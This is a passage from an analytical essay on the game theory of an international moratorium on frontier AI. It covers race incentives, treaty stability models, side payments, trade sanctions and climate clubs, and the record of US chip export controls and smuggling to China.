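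Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, Subversion, which is a two-state version of the single-defector problem. Suppose that the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2 (own calculation). The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win without taking the risk. But if the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent, which makes racing worthwhile.

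The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It assumes a moratorium in which two states that pause still get superintelligence eventually, without any risk. A ban that might last for decades, or a pause that left some danger, would be less attractive.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments founded after the Bletchley Park summit of 2023. This shows concern among researchers and the public, and some official interest. It is much weaker evidence of how high C is in the minds of the few leaders who would decide on a moratorium. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the team's plain-language summary from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions for a self-interested pause now hold as a separate question.

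Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion without estimating the risk. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Such an advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, big enough to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions ought to oppose a race, though they don't defend the assumptions themselves.

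If a rival's project threatened to end a state's nuclear deterrent, that state would have reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. A racing state could avoid such an attack only if its rivals did not understand what was coming, if it could hide an enormous project, or if its rivals expected to win, in which case its own victory would be far from certain. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a deadly threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Whoever controlled it could probably overpower the institutions of their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

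In terms of the defection condition, their point is that g cannot be enormous while p and L stay small. This argument works well for war and loss of control. It works less well for the concentration of power, because a ruler who expected to hold that power would count it as a gain, even if it were a disaster for the country's citizens. The argument also does not apply to a government that hopes for a large commercial lead but does not believe in a decisive military advantage.

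### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma (another name for the stag hunt) rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A small example suggests that the disagreement over which game applies is mostly about g, p and L, though it can sound like one about human nature or whether China can be trusted.

Two states face a common hazard, and each would lose 100 in a disaster (own illustration). A state that breaks the limit alone gains 2. If both break it, each gains 1, because a shared lead is worth less. The rows differ only in the added danger.

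| Added danger p | Both restrain | One breaks (breaker, other) | Both break | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 each | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5 each | Both prefer racing |
| 1.5% | 0 each | 0.5, −1.5 | −0.5 each | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 0 each | −3, −5 | −4 each | Stag hunt |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when p·L exceeds 2, the gain from racing alone. A bigger prize raises that threshold. If a lone racer gained 6 and two racers gained 3 each, a 5 per cent danger would also produce a prisoner's dilemma. Because both sides share the hazard, the best reply to a breach in every row is to break the limit too, so mutual racing is always an equilibrium. People who call the situation a stag hunt claim only that mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

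Whether breaking a limit pays also depends on how fast the other state can respond. In the 1.5 per cent row, the breaker gets 0.5 only while it is alone. If the other state could follow immediately, both would get −0.5, and neither would want to start. Good monitoring can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. For the same reason, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sustain pacing whenever it beats a joint race if they see each other's progress, but at intermediate levels of danger they can't if progress is secret.

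Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation have built a model that, according to Roussel and colleagues, covers both games. In the model, states weigh the returns they earn along the way and their beliefs about the costs and about when human-level AI will arrive. That seems better than choosing the game in advance.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, does choose in advance. He lists five conditions for a hopeless coordination problem and argues that AI development meets all of them, including the condition that each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. He adds that the incentive to defect grows with the number of players. But the two sides dispute whether defecting is better, and the answer depends on p·L. His main test case is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within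 two years. A drone endangers the enemy and hardly threatens the side that launches it, so p·L was close to zero and we would expect escalation. We can therefore learn little from this case about a technology that might destroy its owner. The paper is also preliminary work by a single author who wrote it with AI assistance, so it deserves little weight beside the formal models.

It does at least consider many players, as the 2013 model does. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms, Roussel and colleagues model two states, and Katzke and Futerman focus on the United States and China. With two players, a breach leaves only one other party to respond, so these models can't show whether eight states would keep holding back after a ninth left, which is the question a permissive jurisdiction raises. Roussel and colleagues think two is a fair number for now because so few countries have the computing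 power and talent. They expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to justify on self-interest alone.

Fear of a rival can lead a government to break a limit even when it takes the danger seriously. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expressed the same ranking. Suppose that a government rates disaster at −100 and subordination to its rival at −80 (own illustration). Once it is sure that it will otherwise lose the race, disaster is only 20 points worse than the alternative. An added 5 per cent risk of disaster then counts for only 1 point against the prize of winning, instead of the 5 points it would count for if the alternative were rated at 0.

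That calculation depends on the rival racing, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they cite research that traces the story of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence almost entirely to American sources. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing conditional shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Chinese leaders could be hiding their intentions. But if they are not racing, an American government that broke a limit to keep up would be responding to a breach that had not happened, and China might then feel compelled to follow.

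## When a treaty among many states enforces itself

States that wanted to hold each other to a limit would probably sign a treaty, but they would have to enforce it themselves. The International Court of Justice can try a state only if that state agrees (Finus, 2004, *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*).

Finus lists three conditions for a treaty to last: every member must do better than it would with no treaty, no member may gain by leaving, and no member may gain by staying in and cheating. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, concludes that the real constraint is the temptation to stay outside, not to cheat. His conclusion may understate the problem of cheating on an AI treaty, since a state could hide a breach. But even detecting every breach would not hold a treaty together if its members preferred to leave openly.

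### The membership game

The standard model is a two-stage game from research on price cartels, where d'Aspremont and three colleagues used it in 1983. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco applied it to environmental treaties in 1993, as did Scott Barrett in 1994. Each state first decides whether to join the treaty. The members then choose the contributions that maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own.

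Let Vᵢ(S) be what state i gets when the group S has joined. The treaty has internal stability if no member gains by leaving:

Vᵢ(S) ≥ Vᵢ(S without i), for every member i

It has external stability if no outsider gains by joining:

Vⱼ(S) ≥ Vⱼ(S with j), for every outsider j

A treaty that meets both conditions is self-enforcing. When a state leaves, the remaining members choose again what suits them best, and the leaver faces no other consequence.

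For a summation good, this usually leads to a small treaty. Suppose each contribution gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of 2 and takes 5 from the contributor (own illustration). A state acting alone would lose 3, so it does nothing. Two members would not contribute either, because each contribution would give the pair 4 and take 5. Three members gain 6 from each contribution, so all three contribute. Each of them ends up with 6 − 5 = 1, and every outsider gets 6 without contributing.

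None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop contributing and the leaver would get 0. A fourth member would get 8 − 5 = 3, but it can have 6 by staying outside, since the three carry on without it. Exactly three states therefore join, on the usual convention that a state joins when it is indifferent. (Without that convention, a treaty that nobody joins is also stable, because one signature changes nothing.)

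The number of states in the world doesn't affect how many join the treaty. Among ten states, the three members produce a total gain of 45 out of a possible 150. Among 200 states, they produce 1,185 out of a possible 79,000. *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) gives the general rule that, in this sort of game, the number of members is the cost of a contribution divided by its benefit to one state, rounded up.

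### Large treaties that achieve little

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that when many countries share a resource, a treaty can do little to improve on the outcome they would reach without it. In a 1998 paper, he showed that about 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only if they gain little from it, which economists call the paradox of cooperation. For some problems, even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation.

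The table uses the same ten states to show how this happens. A contribution still costs 5, and only its benefit to each state changes (own illustration).

| Benefit of one contribution to each state | States that join | Total gain if all ten contributed | Total gain from the stable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 350 | 70 |
| 2 | 3 | 150 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

A member stays only if its departure would make the others stop contributing. When contributions are very valuable, the others continue without it, so a member can leave and still benefit. All members stay when contributions are barely worth making, because a single departure would end them, but such a treaty achieves little.

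Treaties with many members often require little of them. Finus counted 186 parties to the UN's framework convention on climate change, which set no specific cuts, but only 38 industrialised countries originally accepted emission ceilings under the Kyoto Protocol. He also cites studies suggesting that several pollution treaties demanded little more than their members would have done out of self-interest. Even if 150 governments signed a treaty on frontier AI, we would still need to check what any of them had given up.

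Karp and Sakamoto show, however, that whether the paradox holds depends on how the cost of cutting pollution rises. If that cost grows with the square of the cut, the stable treaty has three members whether the damage from pollution is large or small. They also cite a count of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements (including amendments and protocols) between 1800 and 2018. Some of these attracted many members and made a difference, and members usually comply even without explicit sanctions. The simple model predicts too little cooperation to explain all of this.

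### When the game repeats

One explanation is that treaties last for years. A state that leaves benefits at once, but the others can make it worse off later. In theory, patient states can sustain a very large treaty by threatening to fall back permanently to a small one if any state leaves.

Such a threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt the states that made it. Barrett's second model in 1994 therefore allows only threats that the members would not want to renegotiate, and its results are as pessimistic as those of his one-off game.

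Karp and Sakamoto are more hopeful. In their model, states can scrap a treaty and open new talks, without knowing whether the talks will produce a large treaty or a small one. If all ten states in the earlier example, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 5, have joined, each gets 15 per round, and a state that leaves gets 18 in the round when it leaves. The other nine would get 13 each by carrying on without it, so they will scrap the treaty only if they expect new talks to be worth at least 13 per round on average. The leaver therefore gains 3 once and afterwards loses at most 2 per round. If it would lose the full 2, it prefers to stay when it weights the next round's payoff at more than 60 per cent of the current round's (own calculation from their model).

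This works only if states are moderately confident about new talks. If they expected another large treaty almost immediately, leaving would cost them little. If they had no hope of one, the nine would never scrap the treaty they had. Karp and Sakamoto call the right state of mind "sober optimism". The range of confidence that works can be narrow. In one example, with 15 countries that give the next round 70 per cent as much weight as the current one, a lasting treaty can have at most seven members. To sustain a treaty of that size, the countries must put the chance that a round of talks succeeds at about 11 per cent, within a range less than one percentage point wide. The range is wider if countries are more patient.

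Repetition helps enforce a treaty only if a state that leaves still has something to fear in later rounds. A state that expected one round of racing to give it an irreversible lead in AI would not care much about those rounds. The threat is stronger if a racing state's advantage builds up gradually, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### A threshold that everyone can see

Fear of a catastrophe can also keep states in a treaty, if they know exactly what would cause it. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) begins with a game that other researchers had run in the laboratory. Six players have €40 each, and unless they contribute €120 between them, they face a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they have left. Under a suitable treaty, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one player leaves, the other five reduce their combined contribution to €84. The leaver must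 then pay the missing €36 itself or accept the risk of losing everything. Either way, it can expect to end up with €4 instead of €20.

In Barrett's main model, effort also reduces gradual damage. In his example with 20 countries, each unit of effort by any country adds 1 to every country's payoff, and a country's own payoff falls by half the square of its effort. If total effort falls short of 600, each country also loses X.

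To reach 600, each country has to contribute 30. A country that contributes less does best by contributing 1, which saves it 449.5 in costs but loses it 29 in gradual benefits. It will therefore contribute the full 30 if X is at least 420.5. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group once X reaches 50. When X is above 420.5, countries need a treaty only to coordinate, and all of them will join it. When X is between 50 and 420.5, they all want to avoid the catastrophe, but each wants to leave the work to others.

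The outcome is much worse when nobody knows where the threshold is. A country that slackens slightly when just above a known threshold brings on the whole disaster, but if the threshold could be anywhere within a range, slackening slightly only makes disaster a little more likely. Barrett finds that uncertainty about the size of the loss, by contrast, makes no difference, because countries use its expected value.

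Barrett's table gives 8,703 as the loss needed to deter countries from cutting their effort if the threshold could be anywhere from 590 to 610. That seems far too high for so little uncertainty. To be certain of safety, the countries would have to reach a total of 610, or 30.5 each. A country that cuts its effort by one unit makes a net saving of about 29.5 and adds a one-in-twenty chance of disaster, so a loss of X = 590 is enough to deter it. Larger cuts would benefit it even less. The last column below uses this reasoning (own calculation).

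| Where the threshold may be | X that makes certain safety worthwhile for the group | X that keeps each country from slacking |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 421 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |

Barrett's conclusion still holds with these lower figures, but cooperation weakens gradually instead of collapsing at the first doubt. As the range widens, the group has almost as much reason to avoid the danger, but each country must fear a far greater loss before it will do its part. This also fits the theory of Barrett and Dannenberg, who expected groups to succeed when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was above, and their laboratory groups behaved much as they predicted.

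Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine, set to go off at a published concentration of greenhouse gases, would solve the problem. Nobody knows the corresponding level for frontier AI, so fear of disaster could only partly support a treaty, which would also need to benefit its members in some other way.

### Treaties for a weakest-link good

In Barrett's two-stage game, the countries' efforts are added together. The members of an AI treaty face a different problem if one careless developer can endanger everyone. In 2020, Caparrós and Finus published a version of the same game that uses the weakest-link rule.

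The members of a treaty now act like a single player whose stand-alone level lies between the lowest and highest of their own. Outsiders match the treaty's level, up to their own stand-alone level, instead of cutting back. As a result, admitting another state never lowers the amount of the good or the combined payoff of the states involved. Nobody has proved this for summation goods in general.

If identical states reach the best equilibrium on their own, every possible treaty is stable and none makes a difference. Laboratory groups often failed to reach it, so Caparrós and Finus also consider the case where states fall further short of the best equilibrium as the number of independent players grows. In that case, a treaty that turns many players into one benefits even identical states, and the only stable treaty includes all of them.

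When states differ and there are no transfers between them, the only stable treaties are those that change nothing. A treaty can raise the level only by including the state with the lowest stand-alone level, but the higher level makes that state worse off than it was with no treaty, so it leaves.

Transfers can change this. Caparrós and Finus use a scheme that gives each member what it would get by leaving, plus a share of whatever remains:

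payoff of member i = Vᵢ(S without i) + αᵢσ

The shares αᵢ add up to 1, and the surplus σ is the members' total payoff minus the sum of what each would get by leaving. The scheme can keep every member in if σ is zero or more, but no scheme can do so if σ is negative.

With such payments, at least one stable treaty always improves on having none. The least interested state and any state that wants a higher level gain jointly by raising it. If either leaves, both return to their payoffs without a treaty, so their surplus from staying is positive. If an outsider then wants to join, the larger treaty is also stable, and states keep joining until no other state wants to.

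### Keeping three states in

An example with three states shows who has to pay whom (own illustration). Each state's payoff is B·Q − Q²/2, where Q is the common level of safety and B is the value the state places on each unit of it. The states are called 1, 2 and 6, after their values of B. A state's stand-alone level of safety equals its B.

Without a treaty, State 1 holds everyone at Q = 1, and the three payoffs add up to 7.5. If all three join, they choose Q = 3, the average of their stand-alone levels, and the total rises to 13.5.

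| | No treaty | All three in, before payments | Payoff from leaving | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | receives at least 2 |
| State 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | receives at least 0.5 |
| State 6 | 5.5 | 13.5 | 7.875 | can pay up to 5.625 |
| Total | 7.5 | 13.5 | 10.375 | surplus 3.125 |

If State 1 leaves, the level falls back to 1. If State 2 leaves, the other two would like a level of 3.5, but State 2 will go no higher than 2, so the level is 2. If State 6 leaves, the other two settle on 1.5.

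State 6 has to pay both of the others. State 1 needs 2 because it has to show far more restraint under the treaty than it wants to. Before payments, State 2 is exactly as well off with the treaty as without one, but it still has to get 0.5 because it could leave and benefit from the restraint the other two would keep up. These payments leave 3.125 to divide. If the three states split it equally, State 6 pays about 4.6 in all and keeps 8.9, much more than the 5.5 it had without a treaty.

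The order in which states sign also matters. A treaty between States 2 and 6, the two that want one, would achieve nothing, because State 1 would still hold the level at 1. A treaty between States 1 and 6 would raise the level to 2 and the total payoff to 12, most of the way to 13.5, and State 2 would match that level without signing. For a weakest-link good, then, a coalition of the willing is a poor start if it omits the least willing state that can build dangerous systems.

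### Why one very concerned state helps

All three states can stay in the treaty because State 6 cares much more than the others. In every case in the next table, all three are again in the treaty and their stand-alone levels add up to 9, so they choose Q = 3 and get 13.5 in total (own illustration).

| Stand-alone levels | Gain over no treaty | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4 | 6 | −0.75 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 6 | 3.125 |
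| 1.5, 1.5, 6 | 3.375 | 3.375 |

If two of the three states are fairly concerned, a treaty among all three is unstable. Each of the two could leave and still enjoy a level of 2.5 from the treaty between the others, so neither will pay much to preserve a level of 3. Together they would pay at most 1.25, but the least interested state needs 2. If only one state is very concerned, it can't rely on another to pay. Caparrós and Finus prove that such a state can make a treaty among any number of states stable, even one that includes them all, if the others are similar enough to one another.

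A larger treaty may hold where a smaller one fails. In one four-state example, three states with similar interests can't sustain a treaty alone, but they can once a much more concerned fourth state joins. This is the opposite of the usual finding for summation goods.

The paradox of cooperation returns in the last row, though. Making the two less concerned states alike raises the surplus slightly but almost halves what the treaty achieves, because they would have reached a level of 1.5 anyway. Caparrós and Finus report in their published abstract that differences that make agreements stable tend to come with low gains. This is only a tendency, since moving from the first row to the second makes the treaty stable without reducing its gains.

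Writing about Covid-19, Caparrós and Finus were optimistic because a few rich countries wanted much more virus control than many poorer ones could provide, and could afford to pay for it. AI is a harder case because the states that would need paying include some of the richest and most powerful in the world, and neither Washington nor Beijing has behaved like State 6.

### If leavers can race

In the example, a state that leaves gains only by making less effort or by enjoying the efforts of others. Suppose it could also win a prize by racing, worth r to each state. The payoffs from leaving then add up to 10.375 + 3r, and the treaty survives only if 3r is less than 3.125, which means r must be below about 1.04 (own illustration).

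The treaty brings the three states a total gain of 6, but a prize worth only about a sixth of that is enough to break it. That is because the payments have to make up for the prize that every member forgoes, including the one that pays. If only two of the three could race, the largest prize the treaty could withstand would rise to about 1.56.

This test assumes that a racer gets r on top of whatever safety remains after a state leaves. Racing might instead destroy everyone's safety, including the racer's. If it reduced Q to 0, a racer would get only r. State 6 would then never race, the other two would have less reason to race, and the treaty would survive up to an r of about 2.8.

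Negotiators may be able to reduce r through the treaty's design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which deals with safeguards built into AI chips, considers which kind of agreement would add least to the first defector's chance of winning the race. Although states could abandon an agreement based on verification quite suddenly, the paper suggests that being the first to do so may bring less of an advantage than under other kinds of agreement, presumably because the others could react just as suddenly. It adds that an agreement becomes more stable the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe, since a state that abandons it then gives up more security.

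### What a state could pay with

Economists usually assume that transfers are money and that they stop when a state leaves. An AI treaty could also offer access to advanced models, chips or a share of AI revenue. The best transfer is worth a lot to a member but loses all its value to that state if it leaves.

Chips do badly by this standard because a state can keep them. Suppose State 6 compensates State 1 with chips, and the chips keep half their value for State 1 after it leaves the treaty (own illustration). State 6 then has to hand over chips worth 4 instead of 2, because half their value also makes leaving more attractive. The treaty's surplus falls from 3.125 to 1.125. The loss would be greater if the chips helped State 1 to race. Leased computing time in data centres abroad would be safer, since the owner could cut it off.

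The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip controls on China, but it has not tied either change to China keeping a limit on frontier AI. Withholding advanced chips, as Amodei proposes, might slow China down, but it would also take away one of the few things the United States could offer that China wants.

Offering a state access to models has some advantages over offering it chips. The provider keeps the weights and can withdraw the service. Serving one more country also costs the provider far less than that country would spend building its own model, so access could be worth more to the recipient than it costs the provider, unlike a payment in money. But the recipient would depend on a rival that might cut it off over an unrelated quarrel, so it would probably value the access at less than its market price. A share of revenue would also stop when a state left the treaty,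 and it wouldn't give the recipient any technology.

Another approach is to lower the cost of restraint. If State 1's cost were half as high, its own stand-alone level would rise from 1 to 2 (own illustration). All three states would then settle on 2 without a treaty, and the total payoff would rise from 7.5 to 13. State 6 would gain 4.5 and could afford to pay a good deal for the change. The payment would also be safe, because State 1 would then want the higher level for itself.

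The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) restricts research that contributes to frontier AI but makes explicit exceptions for safe, specialised uses, such as self-driving cars. A government that can keep most of the economic benefits of AI gives up less by accepting a limit. The exceptions don't replace the military or political advantage that a state might expect from superintelligence, so they would make the limit easier to accept mainly for governments that want growth. The draft lists countries outside the agreement as one of the main threats to it, and its response to open violations starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

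Payments also give states a reason to hide how worried they are. State 6 pays because everyone knows it cares most, and State 1 receives the most because it seems to care least. A government that privately feared AI might dismiss the danger in public and wait for an offer. Other states would find it hard to tell this from real indifference.

Countries that can't build frontier AI could also help pay. They would share in the protection and have no AI race to give up. But the fund would be a summation good, because its size would be the sum of their payments, and each country would prefer that the others pay.

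## Penalties, exclusion and entry-into-force thresholds

Payments won't win over a government that expects to gain more by racing than anyone can afford to offer. The other states can still try to make racing less attractive. Without penalties, breaking a limit pays when g > p·L, where g is the gain, p the danger that the breach adds and L the loss from a disaster. Suppose the others threaten a penalty that would cost the breaker F, and the breaker thinks there is a chance q that they will carry out the threat. Breaking the limit now pays only when

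g > p·L + q·F

The optimist among the ten states expected to gain 2 and lose 1, so an expected penalty above 1 would have stopped it. If all the states share the same hazard, a second state adds no danger by following the optimist, so only an expected penalty above 2 would stop it (own illustration). Stopping a collapse that has begun therefore takes a heavier penalty than preventing one, and fewer states are left to impose it.

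### Threats that other states believe

Governments can easily threaten a large F, but they struggle to convince anyone that q is large. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, notes that punishing usually hurts the punisher too. Deterring a more tempting breach requires a bigger penalty, which hurts the punishers more and so makes the threat less credible. He adds that a threat strong enough to deter states from staying outside a treaty will also deter members from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider.

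Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives an example of a threat that worked. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that might decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. In Barrett's view, the retaliation would have harmed only the United States, so the EU had every reason to carry it out.

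The Kyoto Protocol's penalties were much weaker. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it would have to agree to its own cap for that period, so it could hold out for a generous one and cancel the penalty. The other members could also suspend its right to trade emission permits, but suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits, so buyers would probably object. A treaty on frontier AI would repeat the first mistake if a state's penalty for exceeding its computing limit was being asked to accept a lower one the next year.

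### The trade ban in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It also bans trade between members and non-members in these chemicals and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. According to Barrett, the threat of the ban was enough, and members never had to impose it.

The threat was credible because of what economists call leakage. If members stopped making the chemicals and outsiders did not, production would move to the outsiders, who would sell to the members' customers. A trade ban would prevent this, so leakage gave members a reason to carry out the threat, even though it normally makes a treaty harder to sustain.

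As more countries joined, the market open to outsiders shrank, until staying out made little sense. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (Inside Climate News) calls this a tipping point. Barrett explains that sanctions can turn the decision to join into a coordination game even when the underlying problem is a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose ten states each decide whether to join a treaty (own illustration). A member loses 3 by restraining itself, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that restrains itself alone is therefore 2 worse off. A state gains 1 from each state it trades with, and members don't trade with outsiders. The table leaves out the benefit from other states' restraint because a state gets it whether or not it joins.

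| Other states already in | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 2 |

The first state to join loses 2 from its own restraint and 9 from lost trade. Once six states have joined, each remaining state does better by joining. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) uses the term "tipping set" for a group whose change of course can lead everyone else to follow. For frontier AI, such a group would presumably have to include the United States and the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

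Sanctions by a small group mostly hurt the group itself. If three of ten countries stop trading with the rest, each member loses seven trading partners, while each outsider loses only three. This fits the advice in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, a modelling study, to use rewards while cooperation is low and punishment once it is high. The Montreal Protocol used both, threatening outsiders with trade sanctions while rich members paid for poorer ones to comply. Barrett thinks the payments also made the threat fairer to countries that had little interest in the ozone layer.

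*Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) notes that other treaties, including those on endangered species and hazardous waste, also restrict trade with non-members. An AI treaty could ban members from buying AI services from a permissive jurisdiction. That threat would be fairly credible, because the members' own companies would otherwise lose customers to less restricted rivals. But the ban would lower g only by the value of the lost exports, since the permissive state could still use its AI for its own armed forces and economy.

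The ozone treaty's negotiators also considered banning goods that were made with the chemicals but did not contain them. Experts judged this impracticable, and the members dropped the idea. Members of an AI treaty would have the same difficulty banning goods and software designed with a forbidden model, because the finished product may show no trace of the model.

### Clubs with tariffs

A more general approach is to penalise all of an outsider's exports. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, divides the world into 15 regions and supposes that some form a club. Members keep a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. He tests tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

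With no tariff, no region joins. In one of his examples, the club consists of all the other rich countries and requires a carbon price of $25 a ton. The United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside if the tariff is 4 per cent. Much of that gain comes from tariffs it would levy on the remaining outsiders, and would disappear if everyone joined. But the club's tariffs would cost the United States $15.6 billion if it stayed out, and that alone is enough to make joining worthwhile.

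The results depend heavily on how much the club asks of its members:

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all join | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% secures all the gains from cooperation |
| $25 | 18% | 3% secures all the gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% secures nearly all the gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring everyone in |

If the club requires a carbon price of $100, most regions would rather pay the tariff than cut their emissions so deeply. The club then stays small, so its tariffs cover less of an outsider's trade and hurt less. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price ends up lower than if the club had required $50.

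Frontier AI looks more like the $100 case. The $15.6 billion penalty was about 0.1 per cent of American national income at the time (own calculation). A government that expected advanced AI to add even 1 per cent to its national income would willingly pay such a penalty, even without any military advantage.

Nordhaus's tariffs are credible because small tariffs benefit the country that imposes them. But he assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, which is hard to accept for the United States and China. A tariff high enough to outweigh the potential gains from AI would almost certainly provoke retaliation. Barrett also questions the legitimacy of such penalties, since someone has to decide what each country owes and how severely to punish it for refusing. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement* suggests that governments are unlikely to agree to enforce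 participation, but that if they did, they might bind all the key emitters.

Karp and Sakamoto dispute that treaties need sanctions. They say that Nordhaus relies on one of the simplest models of treaty membership. In their own model, the prospect of new talks can be enough to keep patient states in the treaty. Sanctions would still matter if a single round of AI racing could be decisive.

### Denying chips and computing power

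A state can't train frontier models without large numbers of advanced chips, most of which American companies design. Denying it those chips lowers g directly, even if its government would put up with any tariff. American policy since 2022 gives some idea of how well this works.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and a year later it extended the rules to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and did not formally replace it until November 2026. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* explains that, in the meantime, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent out the computing power to Chinese companies.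 The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) cites an S&P Global estimate that Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

Smugglers have also moved chips into China. US officials believe they have brought in at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. In one alleged scheme, a wholesaler sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a Bangkok company, but the machines went straight to China. The conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to move stickers from the real servers to dummies for inspectors to find. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, comes from smuggled chips, according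 to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. These figures are rough because smugglers hide what they do.

The US government also approved a large supply itself, licensing sales of nearly 900,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of chips, some of them H200s. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) points out that, on the same day, President Trump signalled that he would allow H200 sales to China.

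The controls have some effect. Smugglers would earn little if Chinese buyers could get the best chips freely, and an approved sale doesn't always lead to a delivery. In November 2026 Washington began requiring licences for five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and ordered overseas data centres that serve customers in certain countries to identify who uses their chips. It is too early to tell how much these rules will achieve. On the evidence so far, chip denial makes racing slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

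Chip denial also can't deter a breach if China loses access whether or not it keeps to a limit, because F then cancels out of its decision. To deter a breach, the United States would have to supply China with chips while it kept to the limit and cut it off if it stopped. The threat also weakens as China's own chips improve. Beijing already discourages purchases of American chips to help domestic producers such as Huawei.

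In a 2025 article, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager compared ways to govern advanced AI. They think self-regulation within countries is too weak when the incentives for harmful behaviour are strong. National standards suit the deployment of AI better, but tend to weaken when countries compete to have the laxest rules. For powerful technologies with military uses, the only multilateral approach they find with a strong historical precedent combines non-proliferation with norms about use. Chip controls could help with non-proliferation, but the United States and China have hardly begun to agree on the norms.

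### Treaties that wait for named states

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. Without such a clause, the first of the ten states facing a trade ban to join would lose 11. If the members' duties and the ban begin only when seven states have joined, early signatories lose nothing while they wait. The seventh gains 6 from the others' restraint, loses 2 through its own and loses 3 in trade with the remaining outsiders, so it ends up 1 better off. The other three then join to escape the ban. With a threshold of six, the sixth state would end up 1 worse off and so would not want to join.

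A threshold of ten gives every state a veto. Suppose one of the ten doesn't care about the danger. It would lose 3 through restraint and gain nothing, so it refuses, and the treaty and its trade penalties never take effect. With a threshold of seven, the others could go ahead without it. It would then lose 9 in trade by staying out and only 3 by joining, so it would join.

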